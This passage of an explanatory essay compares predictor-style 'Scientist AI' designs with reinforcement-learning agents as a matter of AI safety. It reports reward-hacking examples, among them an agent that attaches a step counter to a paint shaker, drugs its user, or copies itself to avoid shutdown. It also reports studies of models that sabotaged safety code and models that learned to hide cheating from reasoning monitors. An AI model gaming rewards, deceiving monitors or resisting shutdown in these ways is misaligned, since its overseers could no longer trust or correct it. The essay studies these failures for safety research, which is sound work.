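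Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a test that doesn't require a new field. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did four years later. The training data would include the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, so a model that succeeded would have found a new paradigm without making any observations of its own. A failure would be harder to interpret, because much less text exists from before 1911 and the model might be too weak. Developers would also have to exclude every later document, since even one textbook would reveal the answer.

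## What does the answer change for AI safety?

Most worries about losing control of advanced AI concern *agents*, systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. If a system can understand the world without acting in it, developers might be able to build one that answers questions and has no goals. If understanding requires trial and error, the system needs a reward, and its safety depends heavily on what that reward measures.

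### A system that only predicts

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Scientist AI with two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. A user enters a question X and a possible answer Y, and the system estimates the probability of Y given X.

Each theory's weight depends on its length and on how well it predicts the data, as in Solomonoff's formula. Suppose an AI agent that runs a chemical plant proposes to open a valve. Two theories fit the plant's records equally well, but one takes 20 bits to write down and the other 23, so the shorter one has eight times the weight. The shorter theory puts the chance of an explosion at 0.1 per cent, and the longer one puts it at 40 per cent. The weighted average is

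(8 × 0.001 + 1 × 0.40) / 9 ≈ 0.045,

or 4.5 per cent. Ordinary training might settle on the shorter theory alone and report 0.1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues want to use their system as a *guardrail*, which checks another AI's proposed actions and blocks any whose estimated risk is too high. With a limit of 1 per cent, it would keep the valve shut.

The system is also meant to treat a sentence in a document as evidence that somebody wrote it, and to estimate separately whether the sentence is true. A Scientist AI given the flat-Earthers' library should report that the Earth is probably round and that the people who wrote the books probably believed it was flat.

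Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. Their design keeps the intelligence, limits the system's actions to giving probabilities, and tries to prevent goals from forming. The system trains on a fixed dataset, so it can't improve its score by changing the world. Each question has only one correct probability, so the system can't choose among correct answers based on their effects. It has no memory between questions, so it can't easily carry out a long plan.

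A theory that contained a hidden agenda would also take more bits to write down, so it would start with less weight. This penalty applies to the theories but not directly to the neural network that calculates the answers. Bengio and colleagues expect limited computing power to discourage scheming in the network, because any computation used for a secret plan would make its predictions less accurate. They say this needs more research.

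A Scientist AI could still suggest experiments for people to run. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and a positive result has a probability of 90 per cent under one and 10 per cent under the other. The experiment will provide an average of about 0.53 bits of information about which theory is right. If the probability is 50 per cent under both, it will provide none. The system can rank experiments by how much information they are expected to provide, without preferring any particular result.

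Someone could easily turn such a system into an agent by repeatedly asking what a person with a certain goal would do next, carrying out the answer and entering the result. Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently capable agent must contain a predictor, and this loop shows that a good predictor might need little else to become an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the risk and say that technical safeguards can't remove it without laws and security measures.

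Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. It started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers (TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*). Bengio said he aimed to demonstrate the method with open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI laboratories to fund a version as large as the frontier models. By January 2026 he was increasingly confident that this was possible within a reasonable time (Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución*).

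LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises a mathematical safety case that LawZero published in July 2026. The case's central condition is *consequence invariance*, which means that training never rewards an answer for what happens after somebody hears it. The researchers argue that, under this and other stated conditions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous system, because serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many answers and nothing in training encourages that. The argument is about a design and doesn't establish that a real network would meet the conditions. One flaw in a network's weights can affect thousands of answers in the same direction, so developers would have to check that large errors are uncoordinated.

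### Predictions that change what they predict

A system that only answers questions can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. Suppose somebody asks for the probability that a bank will fail this month and publishes the answer. If the forecast is low, customers leave their money in the bank and it has a 5 per cent chance of failing, but if the forecast is high, they rush to withdraw it and the chance rises to 99 per cent. A published forecast of either 5 or 99 per cent would then be accurate.

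Training on the results could favour the more harmful forecast. With the logarithmic loss that language models use, the average loss is 0.29 bits for a correct forecast of a 5 per cent chance of failure and 0.08 bits for a correct forecast of 99 per cent. A system that learned from its published forecasts would therefore score better by causing the bank to fail, even though it was trained only for accuracy.

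Fixed training data removes this incentive. But a developer would bring it back by trying several versions in public and keeping the most accurate one, which might be the version that caused bank failures.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer. For the bank, that gives 5 per cent, which would still be correct after publication. It works less well for traffic. A side road that would be empty if nobody heard the forecast might be jammed if ten thousand drivers heard it, and drivers need to know about the jam. Also, if the imagined situation contradicts what the system has learned, its probability is zero, and the rules of probability then allow any answer. Bengio and colleagues propose having another copy of the system check whether releasing an answer might do harm.

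### Would an agent be smarter?

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that AIs restricted to giving information will be less intelligent than agents and will lose to them commercially. The commercial argument is that human checks slow an AI down. If a person's checks take up half the time a task needs, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed, so its owner will be tempted to remove the person. People may also stop being useful as checkers. In chess contests between teams that combined people and programs, the people's choices helped at first, but by about 2007 teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes.

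The argument about intelligence is that a learner does better if it chooses its own data. Suppose a system has to find which of 1,024 temperatures a material starts to melt at. If it chooses each test after seeing the last result, it can halve the range every time and find the answer in ten tests. Ten tests at random temperatures would usually leave more than a hundred possibilities. Gwern extends this argument to choices about computation, such as which examples to train on and how long to think about a question.

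He adds that an agent can do anything a predictor can, because it can always decline to act. That is true in principle, but the agent still has to learn when acting is worthwhile. An agent that stops exploring too early, like the gambler who never tries the better slot machine, can end up knowing less than a system that learns from good records.

A Scientist AI could keep some of these advantages, because it can propose experiments and spend longer on hard questions. Waiting for a person to approve each experiment adds little delay when experiments take weeks, but waiting for approval of each command would greatly slow a software agent that may run thousands of them a day.

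Gwern's argument is a stronger objection to the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues say a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. If agents become more capable because they choose their own data, a guardrail that can't do the same will fall behind them. It might still work if judging a plan is much easier than inventing one, just as checking a formal proof is much easier than finding one, but a harmful plan may be hard to recognise.

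Eric Drexler's *Why intelligence isn't a thing* questions the assumption that advanced AI must take the form of an agent. He points out that we call children intelligent for how fast they learn and adults for what they can do. People always learn as they act, but developers can train a model, test it, and then release it with its weights fixed. They can also divide a large job among many models without creating one that pursues a goal of its own. Drexler accepts that powerful agents are possible, but thinks they add surprisingly little value.

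His separation of learning from doing describes current language models well, and it makes safety testing more useful because people use the same weights that developers test. Sutton's continual learning would remove this advantage. If a system's weights changed every day, a test in March would be a less reliable guide to its behaviour in June. Even models with fixed weights adapt to their context, so tests already cover only part of what they may do.

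### A reward that the user can correct

Silver and Sutton accept that a single fixed reward, such as profit or steps walked, won't make an AI do what its users want. The fitness assistant that Silver and Sutton sketch learns at two levels instead, and a simple version might work like this:

1. A neural network builds a reward from grounded signals, such as R = w₁ × (thousands of steps a day) + w₂ × (hours of sleep), with both weights starting at 1.
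2. The agent learns which advice and reminders lead to a high R.
3. The user reports how satisfied he or she is.
4. The system changes w₁ and w₂ so that a higher R goes with greater satisfaction.
5. The agent learns again with the new reward.

Suppose moderate advice leads to 9,000 steps and 7 hours of sleep, for a reward of 16. The agent discovers that constant nagging leads to 20,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep, for a reward of 25. The exhausted user complains a few times, so the system cuts w₁ to 0.1. Nagging now earns 7 and moderate advice earns 7.9, which redirects a large amount of learning and returns the agent to moderate advice.

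Silver and Sutton claim three safety benefits for agents that learn from experience. Such agents can adapt to changes, such as broken hardware, and notice when their behaviour upsets people. People can correct a bad reward gradually, so an agent told to make paperclips would get a new reward before it used up the Earth's resources. Experiments in the physical world also take time, which may limit how fast AI can improve itself.

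They present these benefits alongside risks, including fewer opportunities for people to intervene in what an agent does over a long period. The limit on speed is weakest in programming, which makes up much of AI research.

### Where the measurement and the aim part

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton that future AI will probably depend much more on RL, but argues that their scheme would produce an agent that doesn't care whether its users live or die. In one of his examples, an agent takes the user's step counter and attaches it to a paint shaker.

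If the shaker registers 200,000 steps a day while the user sleeps 7 hours, the original reward is 207. Cutting w₁ to 0.1 still leaves 27, far more than the 7.9 from good advice. If the user complains until w₁ is zero, only sleep counts, and the agent can do best by drugging the user. The reward measures steps and sleep because they usually go with fitness, but an agent that is good enough at raising them will find ways that have nothing to do with fitness.

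More signals would give the system more weights to adjust, but Byrnes argues that every combination of weights leads to some dangerous behaviour, so choosing cleverly between them doesn't help. Using the user's satisfaction as the final goal doesn't help either, because a powerful agent could get the user to report more satisfaction through threats or manipulation.

Developers already deal with such failures by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work well for some time. It stops working when an agent can foresee being switched off and plan around it, for example by behaving well until it has copied itself elsewhere. Silver and Sutton's gradual correction requires that people can see the agent's mistakes and can still change the reward.

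Even a perfect reward might not be enough to make an agent safe. An agent chooses between plans using a learned estimate of how good they are, and receives the real reward only after it has acted. Similarly, people can refuse an addictive drug that would feel good because they don't want to become addicts. For most plans, the reward corrects a bad estimate afterwards, but if the plan is to change the reward itself, the correction comes too late because the reward has already been changed.

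Byrnes shows how particular rewards go wrong, but he doesn't prove that all of them must. Silver and Sutton's reward network could also take the user's conversations as input, and any good language model would classify shaking a step counter as something other than exercise. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes predicts that these failures will return in future systems because programmers write RL rewards in code rather than ordinary language. His prediction seems too strong, since the code can call a language model to judge the result. But a learned judge makes mistakes, and an agent that searches through enough plans will tend to find them, just as a planner finds the errors in a learned simulator.

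Rewarding only short-term results would give an agent less reason to seize control, but Byrnes points out that it would sacrifice the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Silver said on DeepMind's podcast that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making such a system safe needs an enormous amount of research. The safety problem matters most for companies like Ineffable Intelligence, whose investors promise that it will use no human data, because the reward would then be almost the only thing connecting the system to what people want.

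### Values learned from text

Byrnes thinks today's language models are safer than the agents Silver and Sutton describe because of how they learn. Pretraining directly teaches a model to imitate the behaviour it observes, so a model that reads many polite replies learns to write polite replies. An RL agent that sees people queuing for ice cream learns that queuing is a way to get ice cream, but it will wait its turn only if that helps it get a reward.

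Bengio and colleagues see a danger in the same process. People lie, protect themselves and seek power, and a model that imitates them may do so too. Both views could be right, since the written record includes kind people and ruthless ones.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens when RL rewards cheating. They gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL on real tasks where the cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly in unrelated tests. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

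The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction saying that cheating was acceptable. The model cheated just as much, but its bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The reward was the same both times, so the difference came from what cheating meant in context, which the model had learned mostly from text. Apparently RL had made the model more like the kind of person who cheats, rather than simply weakening its human values. In books and on the internet, people who cheat often do other bad things too. Because the researchers taught the model about the cheats, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

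It suggests that human text offers weaker protection than Byrnes's contrast implies, and that developers can influence which human characteristics RL brings out. An agent trained without human text wouldn't pick up a villain's habits from cheating, but it would also lack the habits of a decent person.

### Reasoning that people can read

Developers can check on a language model that reasons in words by reading its reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). During reinforcement learning on programming tasks, a model found ways to pass the tests without solving the problem, such as ending the program before all the tests had run. It often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat. A second model that read this reasoning caught 95 per cent of the cases of cheating, while one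 that saw only the actions caught 60 per cent.

The researchers then lowered the first model's reward when the second model judged that it was reasoning about cheating. With enough training, the first model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. As in the paint shaker example, the reward measured the wrong thing, in this case what the model wrote, when the researchers cared about what it did.

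Rewarding only the final result doesn't punish honest reasoning, so it is less directly harmful, but it also doesn't reward readable reasoning. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1-Zero's reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. Adding a reward for keeping to one language fixed much of this but made the model slightly worse at solving problems. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI later found that OpenAI's o3 used ordinary words, such as "disclaim" and "overshadow", in places in its reasoning where they made little sense. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra invented shorthand for the games in ARC-AGI-3, although the testers could still work out what it meant.

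Readable reasoning can also leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Further RL on correct answers raised this rate at first, but then it levelled off. Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that RL at the scale then in use had not made models' reasoning much less useful for catching misbehaviour, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

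By the end of 2025, evidence from individual models supported the claim that heavy RL destroys readable reasoning, but the broader comparison did not. Developers have used much more RL since then, and results for one generation of models may not hold for the next.

Silver and Sutton expect the change to go further. They think human language is highly unlikely to be the best medium for thought, and that agents could learn more efficient ones from experience, perhaps using lists of numbers in place of words. A monitor that reads text could not follow such thinking, so researchers would have to look for the agent's plans in its network's internal activity. Schut and colleagues looked for AlphaZero's chess concepts this way, but they had the exact rules of chess to help them check what they found. Researchers studying other agents usually would not have such rules.
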